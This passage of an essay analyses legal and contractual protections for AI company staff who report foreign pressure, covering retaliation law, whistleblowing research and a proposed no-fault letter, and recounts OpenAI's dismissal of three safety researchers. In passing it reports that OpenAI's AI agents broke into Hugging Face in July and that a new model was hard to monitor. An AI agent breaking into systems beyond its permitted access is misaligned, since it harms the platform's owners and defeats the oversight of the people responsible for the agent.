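The case would probably depend on the company's records. If four other employees copied files to their own laptops and each got a warning, the company will struggle to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. If it dismissed all four, he will probably lose.

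### When the employee has only a contract

A researcher who reports that an official abroad invited her to tea probably has no claim under section 1102.5, because the official broke no law. If the company dismisses her, she can sue only on whatever it promised, and neither section 1102.6 nor the 90-day presumption applies.

Suppose the evidence suggests a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. Under the signed letter described earlier, she must prove that she lost her job because of the approach or the report, and she fails because the chance of that is only 40%. If the engineer brought a claim under section 1102.5 with the same evidence, he would probably win once he had shown that the report contributed to his dismissal. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. California courts describe that standard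 as requiring a high probability, and 60% is not enough.

A good-cause clause avoids the argument about motive, but "mishandling information" is likely to be on any company's list of causes, and a company may be able to dismiss her for it even if she didn't do it. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall International* (1998), an insurance broker dismissed a senior executive after two employees accused him of sexual harassment. A jury decided that he had not done it and awarded him damages. The California Supreme Court held that the jury should not have been asked to decide whether he did it. Under an implied promise of good cause, an employer needs only an honest and reasonable belief that the misconduct occurred, reached after an appropriate investigation that gave the employee a chance to respond.

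*Cotran* concerned an implied contract, and the parties to a written contract can agree on a stricter standard. If they don't, the company's lawyers will argue that its security team investigated properly and believed what it found. A team of former intelligence officers will usually have extensive documentation to support that argument.

### How often complaints succeed

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, investigates retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley. In its published statistics for recent years, investigators have typically found formally for the employee in about 2% of the cases they closed. About a fifth settled, and most of the rest were dismissed or withdrawn.

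The law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Employees won only 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of appeals to an administrative judge, although the act has the same kind of employee-friendly burden of proof as section 1102.6. He blamed investigators who applied that burden too leniently to employers, and judges who read the law's coverage so narrowly that some cases failed before anyone considered causation.

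These figures don't measure the engineer's chances. Filing with OSHA is free and doesn't require a lawyer, so the total includes many weak complaints. Companies tend to settle the strong ones on private terms, and some employees leave the OSHA process to sue in federal court. The figures also don't separate out reports of foreign pressure, and they exclude section 1102.5 claims, which go through California's labour agency or its courts.

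They suggest that the 50% chance of winning assumed earlier was too high. If the engineer's chance is 22%, which counts every settlement as a full victory, his right to sue is worth about $158,000 instead of $360,000. He will then report only if the chance of punishment is below about 11%, down from about 13%. That is only slightly above the 10% threshold for somebody with no right to sue.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

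The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The researchers dispute the stated reason, which was similar to the one in the engineer's case, so their dismissal is a good test of how much outsiders can find out, even though it did not concern foreign pressure.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that the company did not say what the information was. The Journal's first story named nobody. An update, citing anonymous sources, identified the three as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

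Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

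The three gave different accounts of what happened to them. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. Korbak said talking to METR was his job.

Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) also quotes him saying he lost his job for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations". Press accounts mention no written explanation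 to either of them.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied telling The Information about concerns that OpenAI's new Astra model was hard to monitor, and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that, according to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

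OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas. OpenAI was also finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, which is some evidence against the fear that it wanted to get rid of them. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

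On 22 October, the Journal also reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to the outside safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The company suspected them of giving him details of its model designs, which they deny. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said this was not the only reason for the firings, and that its public statement had not mentioned the app.

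Twenty House Democrats then asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). By early December, none of the three appeared to have sued over the dismissal.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Korbak may have lost his job over the way he talked to METR, and he may also have broken a rule by talking to them that way. To judge the reason, an outsider would need to see the rule, the messages, and what OpenAI did about other employees who used Signal for work. None of that is public, and OpenAI has respectable reasons to keep it private, including the former employees' privacy, the risk of a lawsuit and the sensitivity of the information. Any security team would worry about disappearing messages, which also destroy evidence that might have cleared the sender.

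Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The companies have nearly as much control over what it learns about a dismissal. Suppose a colleague thinks a dismissal is equally likely to be retaliatory or fair. If companies would cite a breach of policy in 95% of fair dismissals and 90% of retaliatory ones, hearing that reason only lowers her estimate of the chance of retaliation from 50% to about 49%.

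A court could learn much more, because a judge can order a company to hand over the investigation file and its records on comparable employees. This gives contract and statute an advantage over reputation. The security team's findings on the phones also matter to the engineer. People often use disappearing messages to protect relatives who live under an authoritarian government, and a team that examines his phone after his report may find some.

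### Telling protection from punishment

The reason for a dismissal is easier to prove, because the company has to claim that the employee did something wrong. When it instead narrows the engineer's access after he reports foreign pressure, it can openly give the report as its reason. Narrowing his access may well be right, since moving him to less sensitive work makes a damaging leak less likely.

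Nobody can directly observe the head of security's motive, so it is more practical to judge the restriction itself. A protective restriction should leave pay and grade unchanged and end on a fixed date unless the company gives fresh reasons to renew it. The company should put its reasons in writing, and someone other than the person who imposed the restriction should review it.

A test for retaliation that looked only at pay would miss some punishments. Sheila White drove a forklift for the Burlington Northern railway, which moved her to heavier and dirtier work on the track after she complained about her foreman's sexist remarks. Her pay and job classification stayed the same. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict that this was retaliation, because such a move could discourage a reasonable worker from complaining. White's case was about discrimination,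 but the reasoning also fits an AI researcher who keeps his salary and loses access to the computing cluster.

The engineer reports that his brother has been threatened and loses access to the newest model's weights and training code. A colleague reports a stranger who befriended her at a gym, and her manager tells her to skip meetings about the same model "for now".

| Test | Engineer | Colleague |
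|---|---|---|
| Are pay and grade the same? | Yes, and his manager may not count the restriction against him in reviews | At first, but nine months later a rating of "limited impact" cuts her bonus |
| Is there an end date? | 90 days | None |
| Are there written reasons? | One page, which links the limits to what the caller demanded | None |
| Does someone else review it? | The chief scientist, after 60 days | No, her complaint goes back to the manager who restricted her |

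The engineer faces the more serious threat and loses more access, yet the engineer's restriction looks protective, while the colleague's looks like punishment even if her manager meant no harm. Both restrictions would have passed an equal-pay test on the day they began. The missing date and page of reasons would have exposed the colleague's restriction nine months before her bonus did.

The engineer's case gets harder on day 90, because his brother still lives in the same country. The company could renew the restriction every three months, each time with a truthful page of reasons, and end his career in the field without failing any test. A sensible limit is one renewal, after which the company must restore his access or offer him permanent work with comparable prospects. Sometimes the company will have no such work, and the restriction will then harm him even if the company's motive is honest.

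A lawyer might prefer to test for retaliation by asking whether the company would have imposed the same limits if it had learned of the threat from the FBI. That test is fair, but it doesn't show whether employees will report. The engineer compares his position after a report with his position if he says nothing, in which case the company may never find out. So even a consistent, well-reasoned and lawful restriction can lead his colleagues to keep quiet.

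How much a restriction deters employees from reporting depends on its size. In the earlier example, the fear of losing access and prospects was enough to keep the engineer silent. Suppose the company instead tells everyone in advance that every report brings a 90-day restriction on access, with full pay. The engineer values this loss at $40,000. A small chance of dismissal adds $30,000, so his expected loss from reporting is $70,000, less than half his $150,000 cost of silence. He reports, even though he is certain to lose some access.

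## Do promises of protection make people report?

The engineer who expects to lose access for 90 days still reports, but only if he believes the company won't punish him further. A promise can be enforceable in court and still not convince him, and the reporting rule uses p, his own estimate of the chance of punishment. Most research on such beliefs concerns people who report their employer or a colleague for unsafe work, harassment or fraud. It applies less well to an employee reporting a threat against his own family.

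### What employees think the law protects

In Pauline Kim's 1996 survey of unemployed workers in Missouri, 337 of the 398 people approached filled in the questionnaire. One question, close to the engineer's situation, was about an employer who fires someone for telling a supervisor that a colleague is stealing. Missouri law allowed the firing, but 79% thought it was illegal. Another question was about a company whose personnel manual reserved the right to dismiss anyone at any time, for any reason. Even then, 63% thought the company could not fire a worker just to hire someone cheaper.

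Kim (1999), in *Norms, learning, and law*, added surveys from New York and California. The three states' laws differed widely, but the answers were very similar. People who had been fired, or whose jobs had included hiring and firing, were not significantly better informed. Kim suggests that workers confuse a norm of fairness, which many employers do follow, with a legal right.

If AI staff think the same way, a handbook sentence might reassure them almost as much as a signed contract, and the disclaimer next to it might do less harm than a lawyer would expect. But Kim asked only what a court would decide, and an engineer who is sure that firing him would be illegal may still expect his employer to do it.

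Her Missouri sample was also very different from the staff of an AI company. Only 1% had earned $75,000 or more a year in their last job, and about 13% had a college degree or some graduate education. The survey recorded sex, age, race, education and income, but not citizenship, so it can't show whether visa holders make the same mistake.

Someone whose right to stay in the US depends on an employer may wrongly assume that American employment law protects only Americans. The US government tells employers on its page *Safety and Health* that protection from retaliation applies regardless of immigration status and covers threats to call the immigration authorities. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* argues that workplaces become less safe when workers are deterred from complaining. Immigration enforcement mostly threatens people without legal status. An engineer on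 an H-1B has legal status but could lose it within 60 days of a dismissal, so he has some of the same reasons to keep quiet.

### What AI staff and foreign-born scientists fear

Some evidence suggests that AI staff underestimate their right to report concerns to the government. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, describe an anonymous survey in which AI employees either did not know where to report concerns or feared retaliation for reporting them. One respondent had not known of any government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. That belief is usually wrong for a suspected crime, because federal law lets people disclose even trade secrets to officials in confidence to report one. Another respondent thought an anonymous tip to a journalist might be the most effective way to raise an urgent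 concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel.

Wilson and colleagues left the survey's figures for a later publication and were campaigning for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Their quotations show that some AI staff have these fears, but not how many. The survey was also about risks from AI, and someone willing to accuse his employer of recklessness may feel differently about reporting a foreign agent.

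The best-known figures on foreign-born researchers come from universities. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22, towards the end of a Justice Department programme that had prosecuted several academics over undisclosed links to China. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 42% were afraid to conduct research. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

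Many of these people were citizens or permanent residents with tenure, so they had much more job security than an AI engineer on a visa. They mainly feared the government, which an employer's promise does not bind. The last figure is the most worrying for a company that wants reports, because grant applications require scientists to disclose foreign ties, and nearly half would rather give up the money. But the survey reached people partly through a group that campaigns on the issue, so the most worried may be overrepresented.

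### Can a promise remind people of the danger?

One small experiment suggests that a company can discourage staff from reporting by listing everything it promises not to do to them. The American Accounting Association's *Emphasizing protections against retaliation inhibits whistleblowing, new research suggests* describes how James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault tested 68 students on a graduate auditing course, who had about a year's experience as auditors on average. The students read about a junior auditor who finds that the partner in charge has broken the profession's rules on independence, then rated how likely the auditor was to use the firm's hotline, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely).

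Half of them read only that the hotline was a way to report improper conduct and that reports were anonymous. The other half also read that nobody who reported would suffer intimidation or retaliation, including threats, harassment, and loss of a job or promotion. The average rating was 5.97 without the list and 5.09 with it. The list also raised the perceived risk to the auditor's career by about 25%. (The association's release gives the two risk scores as 4.97 and 6.18 but seems to attach them to the wrong groups, since the researchers themselves describe an increase.)

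Wainberg and Perreault think that the vivid list made students imagine the punishments. If so, a company could discourage reports with a well-meant list of protections. The engineer in the earlier example reports only if he puts the chance of punishment below 10%. If reading the list raised his estimate by a quarter, from 9% to just over 11%, he would keep quiet.

This evidence alone is too weak to justify rewriting a policy. The students predicted what a fictional auditor would do and had nothing at stake. The longer text also told people to take complaints of retaliation to their direct supervisor or the personnel department, which might worry anyone whose supervisor is the problem. The engineer already knows, without reading a list, that he could lose his job and visa. The effect should be strongest for people who had not thought about retaliation, such as a new graduate who has met a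 friendly stranger at a gym.

*Words To Assure Protection for Whistleblowers Can Evoke Fear* (Hellegaard, 2016) reports that the researchers suggested companies describe their commitment to good governance and ethical behaviour instead of dwelling on explicit protections. They also suggested publicising cases in which an employee reported misconduct successfully. They did not recommend dropping the ban on retaliation. Publicised cases might reassure the engineer more than any wording, but a company could seldom publicise a case like his without endangering someone's family.

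### True and false reports in the laboratory

Wainberg and Perreault's students read about a promise that nothing enforced. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018), a working paper that became a journal article in 2020, reports an experiment in which the computer enforced the protection by preventing employers from dismissing protected employees.

The experiment involved 600 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, who played for money in groups of four. The employer could break a rule to profit at another player's expense. The employee could then report the employer to the prosecutor, truthfully or not, and the prosecutor could pay for an investigation that revealed the truth. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who would then earn nothing for that round. Some employees were highly productive, and others were so unproductive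 that the employer would gain by replacing them. Each session had 30 rounds, and the groups changed after every round.

The table shows how often employees sent a report under three sets of rules.

| | No protection | Any report protects | Only a confirmed report protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive employee, employer broke the rule | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Productive employee, employer did nothing wrong | 14% | 38% | 5% |
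| Unproductive employee, employer broke the rule | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Unproductive employee, employer did nothing wrong | 23% | 81% | 19% |

Protection clearly made people more willing to report real misconduct. It also led to many false reports, and not only from employees who expected to lose their jobs. Ten of the 44 people who played a productive employee with an honest employer always sent a false report. They were more averse to risk than those who never sent one, and Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that they were protecting themselves against dismissal, although it hardly ever happened.

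Prosecutors responded by trusting reports less. They investigated 93% of reports when there was no protection and 65% when any report brought protection. Partly as a result, employers broke the rule about as often as before.

Without protection, employers dismissed about 30% of the productive employees who reported, compared with 1% of those who stayed silent. Each dismissal cost the employer money, because the replacement was less productive. Some employers thus accepted a loss to get rid of someone who had reported them, whereas the commitment problem described earlier assumed that a company punishes a reporter only when it gains by doing so. A head of security has less reason to resent the engineer, because the engineer hasn't accused her of anything.

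Protecting only confirmed reports kept most of the true reports and removed most of the false ones. Reporting of real misconduct fell only slightly in a version where investigations missed 30% of it. But a company's investigations will miss far more than 30% of foreign approaches. The company can check whether the engineer's phone received a call, but it may never learn who a stranger at a conference worked for. An employee who is protected only after his report is confirmed will probably not mention the stranger.

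False reports may also be less common outside the laboratory, where lying to the security team can end a career. Suppose that in a company of 1,000 people, foreign agents approach 20 in a year and ten of them report it. When the company starts protecting everyone who reports, 18 of the 20 come forward and 1% of the other 980 invent an approach. The company now gets about 28 reports, roughly 65% of them true. It has to investigate ten false stories, and perhaps keep ten people it would rather dismiss, but it hears of eight more real approaches. If early warning of each is worth $1 million, as in the earlier example, the protection is worth offering.

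### When losing a job costs less

Economists have also used changes in unemployment benefits to study real complaints. More generous benefits reduce what a dismissed worker loses but do nothing to stop an employer from retaliating, so in the reporting rule L falls and p stays the same.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that workers in the United States filed more safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in unemployment benefits. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. Higher benefits reduce what workers lose if they are fired, which should matter most in these firms.

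Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied the opposite change, North Carolina's 50% cut to unemployment insurance after the Great Recession. Harassment charges became over 30% more selective, meaning people held back weaker cases and brought stronger ones. This should worry a company that wants early warning, because when losing a job would be ruinous, the engineer might still report a threat to his brother, but a colleague might not mention the stranger at the gym.

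Unemployment benefits hardly matter to an AI engineer who stands to lose $1.5 million. California has long capped them at $450 a week, or about $12,000 over six months, and a dismissed H-1B worker often can't claim them because he isn't free to take any job he is offered. But the studies suggest that people respond to the size of the loss even when their opinion of the employer stays the same. A company could therefore get more reports from staff who don't trust it by making sure that anyone dismissed after reporting keeps their shares and has money to live on while looking for a new sponsor.

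### Limits on firing

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, courts in most states began to let employees sue when a dismissal violated public policy, for example when an employer fired someone for claiming compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) compares states that adopted the rule at different times. Adoption reduced rates of workplace injury and illness by 11% to 13%. The effect appeared the year after adoption and lasted several years.

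Laws passed by state legislatures worked less well. Johnson and colleagues found weak evidence that whistleblower statutes reduced injuries and no evidence that statutes protecting injury claims did, but statutes with larger penalties had a larger effect. The court-made rule exposed employers to punitive damages, which can be very large. The $10,000 penalty in California's whistleblower law may therefore have little effect, although that law also allows punitive damages in serious cases.

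Kim found that workers in different states have nearly the same beliefs about the law, yet these findings show that a court ruling in one state can reduce injuries there within a year. The most likely explanation is that employers' lawyers read the ruling even though workers didn't. Employers would then have had more reason to fix hazards, whether or not workers felt safer complaining. Similarly, a signed no-fault agreement could improve a company's treatment of staff who report long before its staff trusted the agreement, though the company would still miss reports in the meantime.

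The effect on injuries was also larger among unionised employers. Unions explain the rules to injured workers and help them file claims, and an independent lawyer could do the same for the engineer.

Research on patents offers more indirect evidence about belief. *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* (Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, 2014) starts from a problem much like the engineer's. A company wants its researchers to work hard on a risky idea, but once the idea succeeds, it can threaten to fire them unless they accept a smaller share of the gains. Researchers who foresee this put in less effort. The study used patent data to compare states before and after their courts limited dismissal, and found that innovation rose. The good-faith exception, which bars employers from, for instance, firing someone just before a large payment is due, had the strongest effect.

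In *Labor Laws and Innovation*, Acharya and colleagues found a similar pattern across countries. They describe strict dismissal laws as a "commitment device" that stops firms from punishing short-run failures. If that is right, the laws made it harder for employers to punish employees afterwards, so employees took risks that their employers wanted them to take. A no-fault promise is supposed to have the same effect.

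But nobody in these studies asked the firms' researchers what they believed. Firms that find it harder to dismiss people may also choose and train them more carefully, which could raise the number of patents without any change in trust. An inventor has time to learn how his employer treats others, while the engineer may have one evening to decide whether to report. California's courts have since narrowed the good-faith duty, which under *Guz* protects only what the parties agreed to.

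Limits on firing can also reduce employment. Autor, Donohue and Schwab (2006) found in *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* that the implied-contract exception reduced state employment rates by 0.8% to 1.7%. They found no robust effect from the public-policy and good-faith exceptions. Of the three, only the implied-contract exception could cover almost any dismissal. A no-fault promise that covers only people who report foreign pressure would affect a handful of staff, so the finding gives a company worried about the expense of job security little reason to withhold one.

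### Reports from defence contractors

The closest existing system to a no-fault scheme requires cleared US defence contractors to report suspicious contacts. According to IANS, reports fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000 in a year, which looks alarming because the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency identified slightly more incidents.

Reports may have fallen because contractors stopped forwarding junk, such as mass emails from unknown foreign students, rather than because cleared staff became afraid to speak. The agency identified about eight incidents for every 100 reports in the earlier year and about 13 in the later one, which could mean that contractors kept sending what mattered. A company's security office usually decides what to send, so a change in its instructions or spam filter could remove thousands of reports without any employee behaving differently.

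Fear could produce the same pattern. When harassment victims had more to lose, the charges they still filed were stronger. Frightened engineers might stop mentioning odd conversations and report only obvious attempts at recruitment, which would raise the share of useful reports. To tell these explanations apart, the agency would have to publish the number of reports per cleared employee and separate email contacts from in-person meetings. It would also help to know whether reports fell more among people with relatives abroad.

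In the early 2000s, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies asked cleared staff about reporting by supervisors and co-workers, in a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre. They found people willing to report behaviour with an obvious link to national security, but reluctant to report a colleague's drinking or emotional problems, partly because they did not want to damage his career. An employee who reports foreign pressure on himself does not have to inform on a colleague, but he puts his own career at risk.

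Mental health treatment is a closer comparison, because employees who seek it must report a possible weakness of their own. Many cleared staff have avoided counselling for fear of losing their clearance. Yet the government has said that it denied or revoked fewer than 100 clearances solely because of a psychological condition, out of several million decisions in the years before 2020. It publishes such figures to persuade people to seek help, but the fear has persisted. So p may change slowly even when an employer has an excellent record and publishes it.

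Defence contractors also differ from most AI companies in ways that should make reporting easier. Their staff have a duty to report and can lose their clearance for hiding a contact, which raises S. Nearly all of their staff are also citizens. An AI company with many visa holders and no such duty should expect more of its staff to stay silent, even if they trust it just as much.

### How to test the promise directly

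The findings on job loss probably apply best to the engineer, because a person doesn't have to understand the law or trust his employer to see that being dismissed would hurt him less. The laboratory results on true reports should also apply in direction, but not in size, because those students risked only a few euros and nobody was threatening their relatives. Kim's results are the hardest to apply because they come from people who could stay in the country whatever their employer did.

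A better test would ask AI staff directly. Several companies could let an outside research team describe to their employees a foreign approach, either the stranger at the gym or the call about a brother. The team would randomly assign each person to see no promise, a handbook sentence or a signed letter, then ask whether they would tell the security team within two days. It would also ask how likely they thought they were to lose their job or their access after reporting. The second question matters because a promise can increase reporting by showing that the company wants reports, even if staff still expect to be punished for making them.

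Such a study would have to be fairly large. If half of visa holders would report without a promise and 60% would with a signed letter, the team would need about 390 visa holders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That makes 1,170 across the three groups, plus as many citizens for comparison. The team could protect honest answers by mixing in random false ones, a method that worked in the Bangladeshi factories.

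What people say they would do is still weak evidence of what they do. Companies already test their staff by sending fake phishing emails and counting how many people report them. If employees had agreed in general to such tests, a company could give the signed letter to half its teams and, some months later, hire someone to pose as an overly curious consultant. It could then compare how many people in each half reported him. Staging a threat to someone's brother would be unethical, but if the survey predicted well who would report the consultant, its answers about the brother would deserve more trust.

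## What a binding and believable promise would contain

No AI company appears to offer the signed no-fault letter proposed here. The letter combines protections that pilots, union members and senior executives already rely on, and each term is meant to prevent a particular way of breaking the promise.

### The clause and the good-faith report

The central clause might read:

> If you report in good faith that a foreign state, or someone who may be acting for one, has approached, induced or threatened you or your family, the company will not dismiss you, demote you or cut your pay because of the approach, the report, or any risk it infers from either. This protection lasts for three years after your report. A report is in good faith if you honestly believe it, even if you are mistaken and even if nobody broke the law. This promise overrides the at-will term in your offer letter.

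If the promise bars punishment for being approached as well as for reporting it, the head of security can't justify punishing an engineer by saying she acted on the threat to his brother rather than on his report. The approach need not be a crime, so the clause also covers an approach by a stranger at the gym or an official's invitation to a researcher to have tea. A summary for staff should mostly describe what the company will do for them, since a long list of forbidden punishments may frighten people who had not thought of any.

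The promise also needs a clause for small breaches that come to light through a report, such as the design note that the engineer copied to his laptop. Pilots have had a similar protection since the 1970s. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a programme run by NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation. An AI company could likewise promise that a minor breach it discovers only because of a report will lead to a warning at most. The same clause could protect an employee who met a friendly consultant three times before becoming suspicious, provided he gave away no secrets. The company would give up the power to punish some carelessness, but that would harm it less than never hearing about the consultant.

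### A reviewer who decides before the dismissal

A company can break the clause by inventing or exaggerating another reason for dismissal. To prevent this, the agreement would let the company dismiss an employee within three years of a report only if it first proved to an independent reviewer that it had good cause. Good cause would mean misconduct listed in the agreement, persistent poor work, or a layoff that would have included the employee anyway.

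Union contracts, the precedent for this, commonly require just cause for discipline and have an outside arbitrator decide whether the employer has shown it. Arbitrators usually check whether the employer treated other people the same way for the same conduct, which is what the engineer most needs someone to check about his laptop. The agreement should also say that the reviewer decides whether the misconduct happened. Otherwise the company will argue, as employers can under *Cotran*, that it only needed an honest and reasonable belief that it happened.

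Union arbitrators normally rule after the dismissal, but an H-1B worker can't wait that long. Under this promise, the reviewer would rule within 30 days, and the engineer would stay employed and paid until then. The company could cut his access during the review if it had a security reason. Courts rarely order an employer to take someone back, and a review before dismissal would largely avoid that problem.

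The reviewer could be a retired judge whom the company and the employee choose from a list. If the company alone chose her and might hire her again, she would have a reason to please it. Each review might cost $50,000, but the total would be small because a company that keeps its promise will seldom want to dismiss someone who reported. Delay would cost the company more, since it has to keep paying a person it may have good reason to dismiss.

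### Money that new managers cannot withhold

If the employee's job ends without good cause, the company would owe him one year's pay, and his shares would continue to vest as though he had stayed. The same would apply if he resigned because the company had cut his pay or kept him permanently away from comparable work. These terms would give the engineer about $1.2 million of the $1.5 million he stands to lose. That is close enough to his actual loss that the terms have a good chance of being enforceable under the rule against penalties.

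Executives often have a similar arrangement called a change-of-control plan, which pays them if a new owner dismisses them. Twitter's case shows how much such a plan depends on who holds the money. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Request for Judicial Notice and Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes four top executives' claim that formal plans from 2014 and 2017 entitled them to a year's salary plus their unvested stock at the acquisition price. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, dismissed them and did not pay. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the executives claimed $128 million and accused Musk of inventing misconduct, while he and the company said the executives had performed badly. The case settled on undisclosed terms in October 2025, three years after the takeover.

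The executives had a written plan and could afford good lawyers, but they still had to sue. A trust can reduce this problem by moving the money out of the company's control before a dispute begins. The usual device is a rabbi trust, named for a rabbi whose congregation set one up to secure his deferred pay. The Internal Revenue Service approved that trust in 1980.

*Rabbi Trusts* (Prame and McGuiness, 2004) explains how these trusts deal with a takeover. An independent financial institution acts as trustee. On or before the change of control, the company must deposit enough to cover what it owes employees, and it generally can't take the money back until it has paid them. The trustee often then decides who gets paid, without taking orders from the new managers. Some trusts also forbid amendments without the employees' consent, and some include a fund for their legal costs. The lawyer Poerio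 suggests that executives at risk in a merger ask for a trust that stays almost empty until the company fills it as a condition of closing the deal.

A rabbi trust doesn't protect employees if the company fails, because the company's creditors can take the money. DarrowEverett's *Deferred Pay at Risk* describes how executives at Steward Health Care, an insolvent hospital company, stood to lose millions that way. A company can put the money beyond its creditors' reach, but then the employee may owe tax before he receives anything. The IRS's *Nonqualified Deferred Compensation Audit Technique Guide* (2024) explains that money in such a trust or escrow account becomes taxable once the employee no longer runs a substantial risk of losing it. The engineer would receive the deposit only if he lost his job without good cause, so he could probably defer the tax until then. But the guide mainly describes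 payments that depend on future work, so a company should get tax advice before relying on that deferral. A 2004 law also heavily taxes an arrangement that starts with a rabbi trust and moves the money out of creditors' reach if the company's finances worsen.

#### Where the executive model fails for ordinary staff

Federal pension rules are one obstacle to extending these trusts to all staff. A deferred-pay plan is exempt from most of those rules only if it mainly serves a select group of managers or highly paid employees. Severance is easier to extend, because under Labor Department rules a plan that pays no more than twice an employee's annual pay, within two years of departure, generally doesn't count as a pension plan.

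Ordinary staff also tend to have weaker documents. Twitter's employees had emails, an FAQ and assurances at company meetings. A class action on behalf of about 6,000 of them sought severance of up to six months' pay plus a week for each year of service, but the company had offered one month. CNN (2024) reports that Judge Trina Thompson dismissed the case because federal benefits law covers only plans with an ongoing administrative scheme, and Twitter had promised only cash payments. The Labor Department supported the employees on appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, X Corp. Settle $500 Million Twitter Severance Lawsuit*.

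That settlement failed after the two named plaintiffs disavowed it in October 2025, and in December the appeals court let them drop their appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Workers Can Dismiss Appeal of Severance Case* (2025) reports. Six more senior former employees did better with contract claims based on similar communications, which a magistrate judge recommended should go forward, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Severance Lawsuit Should Advance After Trim, Judge Says* (2024).

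For a no-fault promise, the company should sign an agreement with each employee and fund it when he reports, without waiting for a takeover. It would put one year's pay in escrow and his unvested shares in trust. The escrow agent would pay him unless the reviewer had found good cause, so a new owner could not keep the money just by accusing him of misconduct. The shares need no protection from creditors, since they would be worth little if the company failed.

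The deposit costs less than it seems to. If a year's pay is $300,000 and the company could have earned 5% on it, each deposit costs $15,000 a year. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 staff, staff made 28 reports a year under protection, ten of them false. If protection lasts three years, about 84 people would be covered at any time, at a cost of about $1.3 million a year. The eight additional early warnings were worth $8 million.

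### Time to arrange a new visa

Money doesn't let a dismissed visa holder stay in the country. Workers on H-1B, L-1, O-1 and several other visas have a 60-day grace period after losing a job, but in September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed to abolish it. Without it, they would usually have to leave as soon as the job ended. Mehta, in *Guide to Terminated Noncitizen Workers*, recalls that before 2017, when there was no grace period, someone who lost a job on Friday and flew home on Sunday had to disclose a violation on future visa applications.

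The existing rule remained in force while the department considered comments, which numbered 31,383 by 10 November, according to IANS's *H-1B grace period plan draws 31,000 comments* (2026). Employers have objected too, with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asking the department to withdraw or narrow the proposal (Shen, 2026, *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*). A former president of the immigration lawyers' association says such rules typically take more than a year to finish (quoted in Manifest Law, 2026).

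Visa holders can't fully rely on the 60-day grace period. Fragomen's *United States* (2026) notes that officials have begun to refuse it more often. An employer that dismisses an H-1B worker must also tell the government, and the law firm Fredrikson has seen withdrawn visa petitions trigger removal notices within the 60 days.

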